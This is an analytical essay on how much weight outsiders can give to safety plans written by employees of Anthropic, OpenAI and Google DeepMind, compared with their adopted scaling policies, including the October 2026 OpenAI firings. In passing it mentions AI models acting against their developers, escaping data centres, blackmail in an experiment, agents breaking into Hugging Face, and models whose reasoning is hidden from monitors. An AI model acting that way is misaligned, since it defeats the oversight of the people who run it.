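# How much authority the personal safety plans of frontier AI lab employees carry

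## Personal safety plans and official scaling policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models, which are some of the world's most capable AI systems. All three companies accept that such systems could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by working against the people who run them. Two kinds of document set out what the companies might do about this. An official scaling policy is adopted by a company and ties its safeguards to how capable its models are. The main ones are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A personal safety plan is an employee's account, written in their own name, of what the developer should do to keep advanced AI safe.

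Employees usually mark their personal safety plans as their own views, but outsiders often read them as the company's real plan. That reading is sometimes roughly right, though it can be wrong in several ways, so it helps to know what personal plans and official scaling policies normally contain.

### What an official scaling policy contains

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a scaling policy, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found that nine of the policies set capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include some arrangement for oversight and for revising the policy.

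A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a scaling policy calls for stronger safeguards. Company staff usually set one by describing how a model could contribute to severe harm, then asking what the model would have to be able to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits to having safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

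The company tests a model to find out how close it is to the dangerous level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "early warning evaluations" and for alert thresholds, which are meant to signal that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The safeguards that follow are security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and measures such as monitoring that limit what the model does in use.

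Some thresholds are hard to measure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with the trend likely to accelerate further. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in that year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate.

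Deciding whether a company has crossed such a line takes judgment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic judged in a system card (the safety documentation for a model) that its newest model did not meet its automated-research threshold. The next day, it declared in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both assessments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

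Personal plans also borrow terms from Anthropic, such as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), its numbered tiers of required safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ASL-2 safeguards if the model was still far from every threshold. It could also release a model that had passed a threshold if it had put ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and stopped listing the controls for future tiers in advance, because it had found such lists too rigid. It kept the ASL label for safeguards already in use. For more capable models, it now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control. "ASL-4" and "ASL-5" in a plan from 2024 therefore refer to tiers that no longer structure the policy. According to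 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund at the research organization GovAI, Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

Official policies also specify who makes decisions. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy and receives reports of possible violations. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. By July 2026 the Responsible Scaling Policy had gone through nine versions, five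 of them that year, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page that links the versions and explains the revisions.

### What a personal safety plan contains

Personal safety plans follow no template, but Sam Bowman's *Checklist* (2024) is a good example of what they contain. Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote it, divided the work into three stages based on how capable the company's best models were, and gave goals for each.

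In the first stage, AI cannot yet replace people in all jobs that can be done remotely. Bowman wanted Anthropic to stay close to the frontier and build safeguards that would hold even against a model trying to do harm. He also wanted it to prepare safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. His research bets included scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on complex, open-ended tasks) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). In the middle stage, AI systems speed up safety research, which he described as making them do "our homework." In the last stage, models are broadly superhuman. Bowman thought developers would need to have solved the central safety problems by then, because they would be unlikely to recover from major errors. He expected automated systems to handle any remaining research.

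The RSP is one job among many in this plan. Bowman proposed testing it by imagining that another developer adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thought the worries about advanced AI were mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure to do so easy to see.

### Why outsiders turn to personal plans

Scaling policies describe what a company intends to do when a model reaches a given level, but they mostly leave out how the company expects to get through the whole transition to superhuman AI. For example, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development if a model reaches its Critical threshold for self-improvement, which is fully automated AI research, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its framework leaves open what those safeguards would be and what the company would do with the system afterwards. Google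 allows itself to wait until a model reaches a given level before settling specific mitigations. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about either the tests or the mitigations.

Leaving the details open is reasonable, since a company that fixes them years ahead may fix the wrong ones. But the policy can then be unfinished when a model reaches the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

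Outside readers had already complained about gaps. The watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), judged the second version clearly better than the original but underspecified, especially on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), called the rewritten RSP "a plan of action, not a set of commitments," and still thought it weak on automated research. His description particularly fits one part of the new policy, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress but which it does not treat as hard commitments. The Roadmap somewhat blurs the boundary between policy and plan, though it covers only the coming months and years, not the eventual outcome.

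Company researchers sometimes go further in papers under their own names. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind could train models that share their developers' aims, and how it could contain a model that does not. They expect AI to help supervise AI. They leave new risks from superintelligence to future work, so even this much fuller account does not cover the stage that worries many readers most.

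### Four things that "authority" can mean

The question of whether a personal safety plan is authoritative can mean four different things, and the answer for the same plan can be yes in one sense and no in the other three.

The text may bind the company, so that departing from it breaks a rule. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in its comparison, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. That duty applies regardless of who drafted the framework or whether staff think it wise. Official status alone does not create such a legal duty. Anthropic's Roadmap, for example, is official but leaves the company free to miss its goals. Companies may also write separate documents to address the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework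 as the foundation.

A personal safety plan may come from someone who speaks for the company. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on his personal website, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was clearly stating the company's position when he reported that it had committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. In the same essay, he offered his own outline for AI legislation. Even as chief executive, he cannot change the RSP by publishing an essay, because amendments need the board's approval.

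An employee's safety plan may be evidence of what the company believes or intends, even if it doesn't bind the company. Shah and 29 co-authors write of "our approach" and ask readers to treat it as exploratory. Google DeepMind would break no promise by dropping a technique they recommend, but their paper is still evidence of how the company's safety researchers were thinking in April 2025. A leaked memo would be a more extreme case, since it might be excellent evidence of a company's intentions even though nobody had authorized its release and it bound no one.

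An employee who writes a personal safety plan may have influence on the company's decisions. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky led the development of RSP version 3.0 and defended it in a detailed blog post. The post does not amend the policy, but it is worth reading because he shaped the policy. However, an influential employee may describe the course they are arguing for and then lose the argument, so a junior colleague with no say in the decision might report the company's intentions more accurately.

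A safety lead's statement can shift between personal opinion and company business from one sentence to the next. In November 2026, METR published its findings on the pace of Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, responded in a post on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched "my own," and then that "we" had redacted a lot and planned to publish a further report. The agreement with METR is McCandlish's opinion, but the redactions and the planned report are Anthropic's actions.

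### The order of the checks

Anyone who wants to rely on a personal safety plan has to work out which of these kinds of authority it has, and how much. The authority it needs depends on the use. A journalist who wants to hold a company to a promise needs a text that binds the company, or at least an author who could make the promise on its behalf. Good evidence of the company's intentions is enough for a forecaster guessing its next move.

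A reader can first check the plan itself for the author's disclaimer, their job, and whom they claim to be writing for. The reader can then find out whether the company reviewed the plan before publication, whether it did so for information, comment or approval, and whether colleagues share the author's view. The reader needs the official policy and the record of later decisions only after that, to see what the company has bound itself to do and whether its decisions matched the plan. Assurances about pausing (stopping training or release when the required safeguards are not ready) need a separate comparison because Anthropic has rewritten that part of its policy.

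## Establishing what standing a personal plan has

Most personal safety plans include some explanation of their standing, usually in a preface or in the acknowledgments. Outsiders tend to shorten these passages to "personal views," which leaves out much of their content. A reader can learn more from the disclaimer, the author's job, any mention of permission, the place of publication, and whether the author writes "I" or "we."

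### The preface to the *Checklist*

Sam Bowman says more in the preface to his *Checklist* than most employees do in theirs, and nearly every sentence affects how much authority the plan carries.

Bowman begins by calling the plan his "current best guess" at what Anthropic, "or another similarly positioned AI developer," will need to accomplish. This is a claim about what success requires, not a forecast, since a company can fail to do what it needs to do. He adds that most of the ideas came from outside the company, which loosens the plan's tie to Anthropic a little further.

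Bowman then says that his research group had a broad, long-term mandate, so he was in a good position to know what research the company was doing and why. He also warns that his role tilts the plan towards technical research and catastrophic risks. Leading a research group doesn't include the power to set company strategy, and he doesn't claim to have it.

The preface is most valuable for Bowman's account of where the ideas were discussed. He writes that safety strategy comes up in "countless leadership discussions and Google docs and lunch-table discussions," and that his plan is a snapshot of where those conversations "sometimes go." This makes the plan evidence of what people at Anthropic, including its leaders, were talking about in 2024, as well as one researcher's opinion. But Bowman chose what to include, and he doesn't mark which ideas came up among the leaders and which came up over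 lunch, so a reader can't credit any particular goal to the leadership.

Bowman also writes that he shared this snapshot "with permission," presumably from someone at Anthropic who could have stopped him from disclosing internal conversations. He doesn't say who gave permission or what they were checking for, and they may have allowed publication without agreeing with the plan.

On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the plan also has a note at the top saying that another user crossposted it "with Sam's permission." This is a different permission. It was Bowman's own consent to the repost, so it is not evidence of what Anthropic thought. An archived copy of *The Checklist* from his own site, dated September 3, 2024, has the same preface, and the repost did not change the plan's standing.

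Two statements in the preface reduce the plan's authority. The first is that nothing in the plan is "a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic," so dropping one of Bowman's goals would not in itself break a promise. Some passages describe promises Anthropic had made at the time, such as the safeguards in its scaling policy, but the policy itself bound the company, and Bowman was only describing it.

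Bowman also says that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points. This weakens the plan's standing less than it seems to, because it could be true even if nearly everyone accepted most of the plan. Suppose the plan had 20 major points, and each colleague had an independent 85% chance of agreeing with each one. The average colleague would dispute three points, and about 60% of colleagues would dispute three or more. Bowman's statement could also be true of a badly divided company, because "at least a few" has no upper limit. Either way, it would be a mistake to quote a single goal from the plan as the view of Anthropic's staff.

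### "I" and "we"

After the preface, Bowman alternates between "I" and "we." The sentences with "I" are mostly easy to classify. For instance, he writes that he takes his list of goals more seriously than the division into three stages.

The sentences with "we" are harder to interpret because he uses the word in several ways. When he writes that "we pause" if Anthropic can't adequately reduce a risk, he is summarizing the scaling policy of the time. When he expects "us to rely heavily on monitoring," he is making a prediction. He also writes that for ASL-4 models "we'll commit to putting together a safety case," which out of context reads like a company promise. The preface rules out that reading, so anyone quoting from the middle of the plan should also quote the disclaimer.

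"We" is easier to interpret when the whole company issues the statement. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) offers "our own views," which are the company's views throughout. When one employee writes the text, the reader has to work out whether each sentence gives an opinion, makes a prediction or reports a fact. For example, Bowman reports that mechanistic interpretability is one of Anthropic's main distinguishing research bets. He was in a position to know that, and a disclaimer about opinions doesn't make it less reliable.

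### The same plan on two sites

Bowman published his next plan, *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. He proposes that developers build many largely independent checks on a model, such as audits before release and monitoring afterwards. If a check reveals signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again.

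Bowman's own site has a post dated April 23, 2025 that contains only the plan's summary and a link to the full essay on Anthropic's blog. The summary has the same wording in both places. The post has no disclaimer, but the acknowledgments in the full essay end with "These opinions are my own."

The personal site reads more like a company statement than the company's blog does. It says that "we believe" the approach could remove almost all of a certain risk, and that it "has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research portfolio." Readers learn that the opinions are Bowman's own only if they follow the link to the company's blog and read to the end.

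Appearing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* gives a plan some authority, since the page carries Anthropic's name and it would be odd for the Alignment Science team to host a plan it thought misguided. But the team sets a low bar for what it posts, and describes the blog's contents as research notes and early findings that it doesn't think warrant a full publication. The same blog carries a formal report in which Anthropic gives its own conclusion about the risk of sabotage by its deployed models. A reader therefore can't tell from the venue whether a text is a company finding or one researcher's argument.

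Bowman's statements about staffing are better evidence. He writes that he is setting up a team to test models for misalignment, that colleagues have recently founded another team to improve the methods for such tests, and that Anthropic's "implementation of the agenda" depends on four other groups. In the *Checklist* he had mostly listed work that still needed doing. He also writes that Anthropic "is committed to investing seriously" in these measures, which sounds stronger than anything in the *Checklist*, but he gives no amount or date, so nobody could show that the company had broken this commitment. An outsider can look for the new teams, however, and they make *Putting up Bumpers* decent evidence of where Anthropic's safety research was heading in 2025, regardless of where Bowman published it.

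In the acknowledgments, Bowman thanks 14 people by name for discussions, including Anthropic colleagues and Rohin Shah, who runs the equivalent work at Google DeepMind. Shah could hardly have been approving a competitor's plan, and the thanks don't show that the Anthropic colleagues approved it either.

### Google DeepMind's paper and Shah's interview

Shah is also the lead author of Google DeepMind's long paper on AGI safety (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). Shah and colleagues claim more authority for their paper than Bowman claims for his text. They write that it lays out "Google DeepMind's approach" to severe risks, and one of them is Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. The company also promoted the paper as "our views," first on the DeepMind blog in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025)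 and the next day on Google's corporate blog (Google, 2025).

Some parts of the paper have firmer backing than others. The paper states that the company already carries out its strategy against misuse, meaning people deliberately using a model to do harm, through its Frontier Safety Framework, so those passages describe official policy. The framework also had a section on misalignment by then, as Dragan and colleagues mention, but the paper's summary describes only the misuse strategy as being put into practice through the framework. The paper describes the whole approach as a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution."

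The authors were also still looking for criticism. Samuel Albanie, one of the 30, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that one aim of the paper was to expose the approach to critiques inside and outside the company. He also thought it highly likely that the team would revise the plan within its horizon of about five years. The paper is a company paper because the company presents it as its own. Dragan and colleagues mention two internal bodies that advise on safety, one of them led by Legg, but they don't report that either adopted it.

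Shah covered much of the same ground in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. This time he began by stressing that his opinions were "mine alone" and didn't represent Google or Google DeepMind, so what he said about the plan had much less company backing.

Wiblin kept treating the plan as the company's. He called the paper a "company position paper," and the transcript has the heading "Google DeepMind's actual plan for building AGI safely." When he asked Shah to highlight measures the company was "committing" to, Shah said he was wary of that word and replaced it with "planning to do." Shah had earlier described Google as "very paranoid about commitments," so his choice of verb probably matters more than it would at a company that uses such words freely. He also said his team's role is advisory. If the team objected to a launch and Google's chief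 executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed, Pichai's decision would stand.

The interview has less standing than the paper, but for some purposes it is more useful. It is more recent, and Shah said his team's thinking had moved on since the paper, for example on treating AI agents as possible hostile insiders who get only the permissions they need. He was also franker than the company's blog post. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, because a company can make only a few safety changes at a time and everyone is busy. The interview is also useful for forecasting. Wiblin quotes Shah as expecting that in the medium term Google DeepMind would probably rely on "control" to argue that Gemini, its main model, is safe, meaning safeguards that hold even if the model is misaligned.

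An interview can be recorded months before its release. Wiblin says he and Shah recorded this one on December 4, 2025, but Play Podcasts lists its release date as June 2, 2026. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in between, so Wiblin inserted a note explaining that Shah's remarks about the policy came before the change.

### A scale of standing

These cases, and two more examples, can be ranked by how far the company stands behind the text. A remark that Willison (2026) reproduces ranks near the bottom. An unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of a well-known experiment on blackmail by AI models was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks near the top. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay on his personal blog in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026).

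| Kind of text | Example | What gives it standing | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or anonymous remark | Team member quoted by Willison | The speaker works there | A name and a job that readers can check |
| Personal post or interview | Shah on 80,000 Hours | A named author with a known job | Any sign that the company agrees |
| Post shared with permission | Bowman's *Checklist* | Someone at the company allowed it | Endorsement of the content |
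| Team post on a company site | *Putting up Bumpers* | The company hosts it | The company's own voice |
| Company paper | Shah and colleagues | The company presents it as its approach | A promise to follow it |
| Chief executive's essay | Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* | The author runs the company | Formal adoption |
| Adopted policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board approved it | Permanence, since the company can amend it |

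Permission to publish adds only a little authority to a personal post, but formal adoption adds a great deal, because the company has no rule to break until it adopts the plan.

The scale also doesn't measure accuracy or candor. The anonymous remark about the blackmail experiment may be the most candid sentence in the table, and it comes from the least accountable speaker. A forecaster might learn more from it than from a company paper.

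### Why a chief executive's essay is a hard case

In his essay of about 20,000 words, Amodei warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power," and doubts that its institutions are mature enough to use it. Few readers treated the essay as a personal post, on the same level as Shah's interview, though it would be one if judged only by where it was published. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read it as Amodei affirming his commitment to racing towards powerful AI, and in the next sentence turned to Anthropic's commitment to the same race. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treated the essay as advice for state and federal lawmakers, and noted that Amodei's views on AI policy carry significant weight.

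When a researcher at Anthropic writes that the company should do something, other people still have to agree before it happens. The chief executive can often just give the instruction, so his opinion about what Anthropic should do is good evidence of what it will do, even if he publishes it on a personal blog.

Amodei's plan still carries less authority than a decision, because he can't amend the scaling policy on his own and legislators decide what happens to his ideas for regulation. He also has more reason than any of his employees to consider how his words will be received, since politicians, customers and competitors all read them. Readers may learn more about company strategy from a chief executive's plan than from a researcher's, but less about what the writer thinks.

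Each claim in such an essay is best ranked separately. As with his essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei's reports of what Anthropic has already done are company statements. Any statement of what he wants Anthropic to do next ranks above a company paper and below an adopted policy, as in the table. His proposals for new laws are the opinions of an influential person, and outsiders shouldn't read them as describing how Anthropic will behave if the laws don't pass.

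### Are disclaimers just boilerplate?

A skeptic could object that this reads too much into routine wording. Employees write "opinions my own" out of habit or because their employer expects it, and they would write it even above a plan that matched the company's intentions exactly. The objection concerns the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If 95% of the plans that match company strategy carry the disclaimer, and so do 95% of the plans that don't, the ratio is 1, and a reader learns nothing from the disclaimer about whether the company agrees.

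The disclaimer at the end of *Putting up Bumpers*, "These opinions are my own," seems close to worthless as evidence of what Anthropic thought of the plan. It still matters, because someone who says they aren't speaking for their employer hasn't made a promise on its behalf, even if they say so purely out of habit.

More specific disclaimers are harder to dismiss. Bowman wrote that most of his colleagues would dispute some major points. Those colleagues could have contradicted him, the statement made his own plan look weaker, and no standard formula required it. Shah's correction is similarly hard to dismiss because he had already given the routine disclaimer at the start, yet he stopped more than an hour and a half later to reject a single verb.

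The staffing details are much better evidence than the disclaimers that Anthropic stood closer to the later plan. Bowman gave the *Checklist* a paragraph of disclaimers in 2024 and gave *Putting up Bumpers* five words in 2025. That difference might reflect Anthropic's position, but he may simply have thought that a technical essay on a research blog needed less explanation.

A more cynical version of the objection is that a disclaimer lets a company take credit for a thoughtful plan, and attract applicants with it, while staying free to ignore it. *Putting up Bumpers* does end with an appeal for job applications. A reader can accept this objection and still learn from the plan by discounting the reassuring passages and giving more weight to the admissions. One admission that seems unlikely to attract applicants is Bowman's remark that his approach "largely gives up on" making highly confident,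 principled arguments for safety.

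## Finding out whether the company reviewed the text

Readers can learn from a disclaimer whom the author speaks for, but usually not who read the draft. Review by the employer's communications staff before publication can give a plan more authority but make it less candid. If the staff could have stopped the plan and didn't, the company at least tolerates its contents. But the author may have cut whatever they expected the staff to dislike.

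Company staff may read a text for information, comment or approval, and only approval gives them a veto. The type of review depends on the company and, even more, on the kind of text. Employees seem mostly free to post their own opinions about AI without approval. Writing about their own work more often needs approval, and companies control papers and press appearances most tightly. Nearly all the evidence comes from individual employees describing their own arrangements, so this pattern may not hold for their colleagues.

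### Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, when he was about to start helping Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He describes unusually exact terms, which he agreed in advance. Anthropic must sign off on public writing specifically about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that the communications staff haven't approved the text. He also keeps those staff informally updated about the AI-related writing he is planning.

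Whether Anthropic could veto a personal safety plan under Carlsmith's terms seems to depend on the plan's subject. Carlsmith could publish his views on how governments should slow AI development without asking anyone. A plan for how Anthropic should shape Claude's values would be about his own job, so Anthropic could presumably veto it. Sam Bowman says he shared his *Checklist* "with permission", which fits this pattern because he was describing internal conversations. Carlsmith's terms may be unusual, though. He already had a long record of public writing when he negotiated them, and he doesn't report that other staff have the same ones.

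Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. In the published version, he still writes that he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world, that he doesn't endorse all of the company's past behavior, and that he might have pushed harder for AI regulation. Outsiders can't compare this version with the draft, but reviewers trying to remove criticism would be unlikely to have left those passages in. Carlsmith acknowledges that informal and social pressures can distort what employees say even where the rules are loose. He says he would treat being unable to write roughly what he wants as a strong reason to leave.

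Colleagues can also review a text without involving the communications staff. In 2024 Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied to *Asks for Anthropic*, an outsider's list of requests to the company that included encouraging staff to talk about their views. He said he already felt welcome to do so, provided he didn't speak for Anthropic or share secrets. He also said he routinely ran his comments past several colleagues before posting them, and often redrafted them. He found it hard to avoid misleading statements while keeping confidences, because every claim needed an independent public source and even jargon could reveal confidential information.

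Hatfield-Dodds guessed that most of his colleagues rarely write in public because it is exhausting and readers are often hostile. One critic in the same discussion said it was because Anthropic's plan makes little sense and is therefore stressful to defend. Both could be true of different people. Either way, the colleagues who stay quiet decide not to write before anyone at the company has a draft to review.

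### Google DeepMind

The kind of publication seems to matter a lot at Google DeepMind. A safety researcher there said in a public forum discussion that they needed permission for podcasts and press interviews, and that the company gives it to people it trusts not to produce damaging headlines. The researcher added that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. A provocative tweet, even one that spreads widely, is a much smaller matter than an interview given without permission.

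Part of this was first-hand and part was guesswork about how any large, cautious company behaves. For example, the researcher supposed, rather than knew from actual cases, that someone who caused trouble on a podcast would stop getting permission, and might lose their job only after repeatedly appearing against instructions.

The researcher could say a fair amount in public about the dangers of AI, but noted that technical wording makes a remark harder to turn into a hostile story. For example, saying "self-exfiltration" is safer than saying that a model might escape the data center. The researcher had recently appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and regretted that listeners who assumed they were being completely candid might draw the wrong conclusions. The same caution applies to Rohin Shah's interview on that podcast, because although Shah was frank about Google's wariness of commitments,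 a listener can't tell which subjects he avoided.

Papers go through a more formal process. In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years partly because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He said he had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through, "regardless of what the rules say." He wanted scientific papers without "the puff of a PR release" or the hedging of a legal brief, which suggests that the approval process encouraged both.

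Carlini's complaint is relevant to the long paper by Shah and 29 co-authors, which came out a month later and presumably also needed approval. The complaint concerned security research, though, so it isn't direct evidence of how Google DeepMind treats a plan for safe AI. Readers can take the paper as something the company was willing to publish as its own approach, but a cautious sentence in it is weaker evidence that the authors themselves were cautious.

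Carlini's farewell was a shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues. It left out the specifics of his complaints because he saw no compelling public interest in them. He was more hopeful about Anthropic, where he expected to publish safety research freely while the company kept its work on better models and products private. He admitted that he had received special treatment, and he didn't know whether others could get the same assurances.

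Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain also have contracts with a clause that bars them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. In October 2026, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, posted the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google then dropped the lifetime part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

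British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, roughly one that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. This might protect a researcher who reveals a concealed hazard, but it might not protect one who merely argues that Google has the wrong plan for superintelligence, and that researcher may not want to take the legal risk. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban but thought it would intimidate people anyway.

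### OpenAI

In July 2026, Boaz Barak and Dean Ball both said that OpenAI doesn't tell them what to write. Their statements are useful evidence about personal posts, but they don't establish whether anyone at the company reads the drafts. An employer can limit what staff publish without telling them what to write.

Two former employees complained of such limits. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that he could no longer easily publish on every subject he thought important. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that his team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. Unnamed insiders told WIRED that OpenAI had grown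 more reluctant to publish on economic harms such as job losses and preferred to promote positive findings.

OpenAI denied suppressing research and pointed out that it had expanded its economics work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in an internal message that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI, as the leading company putting AI into the world, was "expected to take agency for the outcomes." That expectation is a reason to handle a company study differently from a university one, and an economist could easily experience it as pressure.

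These accounts don't really conflict with what Barak and Ball said. Cunningham's complaint was about research from a company team, which readers would take as OpenAI's findings. The company has less reason to worry about a post that an employee marks as their own opinion.

OpenAI staff published harsh opinions in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces several in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Mikita Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

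| Kind of text | Company | Who reads it first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | Google DeepMind | Probably nobody | Inference from one researcher's account |
| Forum comment | Anthropic | Colleagues, if the author asks them | Hatfield-Dodds on his own habit |
| Personal post about AI | Anthropic | Communications staff hear of it but don't approve it | Carlsmith on his own terms |
| Post about the author's work | Anthropic | The company signs off | Carlsmith on his own terms |
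| Personal post | OpenAI | Unclear, but the company dictates no line | Statements by Barak and Ball |
| Podcast or interview | Google DeepMind | The company gives permission and may edit | One researcher's account, partly about large companies in general |
| Research paper | Google DeepMind | Internal approvers | Carlini on his own papers |
| Economic study | OpenAI | The company, which limits some work | Cunningham's complaint, which OpenAI disputes |

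### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had co-led a 2025 paper urging developers to make sure people can still read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on its way to an answer. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term.

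The firings followed a leak. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's security team suspected the three of passing secrets about model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with the researcher to disappear on Signal, a messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

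The outsider was Ryan Greenblatt, and at least some of the researchers' contact with him was part of their work. METR had brought him in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the agreement with Greenblatt and that he had first removed company secrets. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

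In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they worked within the norms of the time. They write that staff were still developing the rules for investigations like the Hugging Face one as they went along. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives the reasons each of them reported hearing for their firing. OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and told Balesni that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The three write in the letter that she opened a message by accident, through access she had already asked the IT department to remove, and reported it within minutes.

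Balesni said the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

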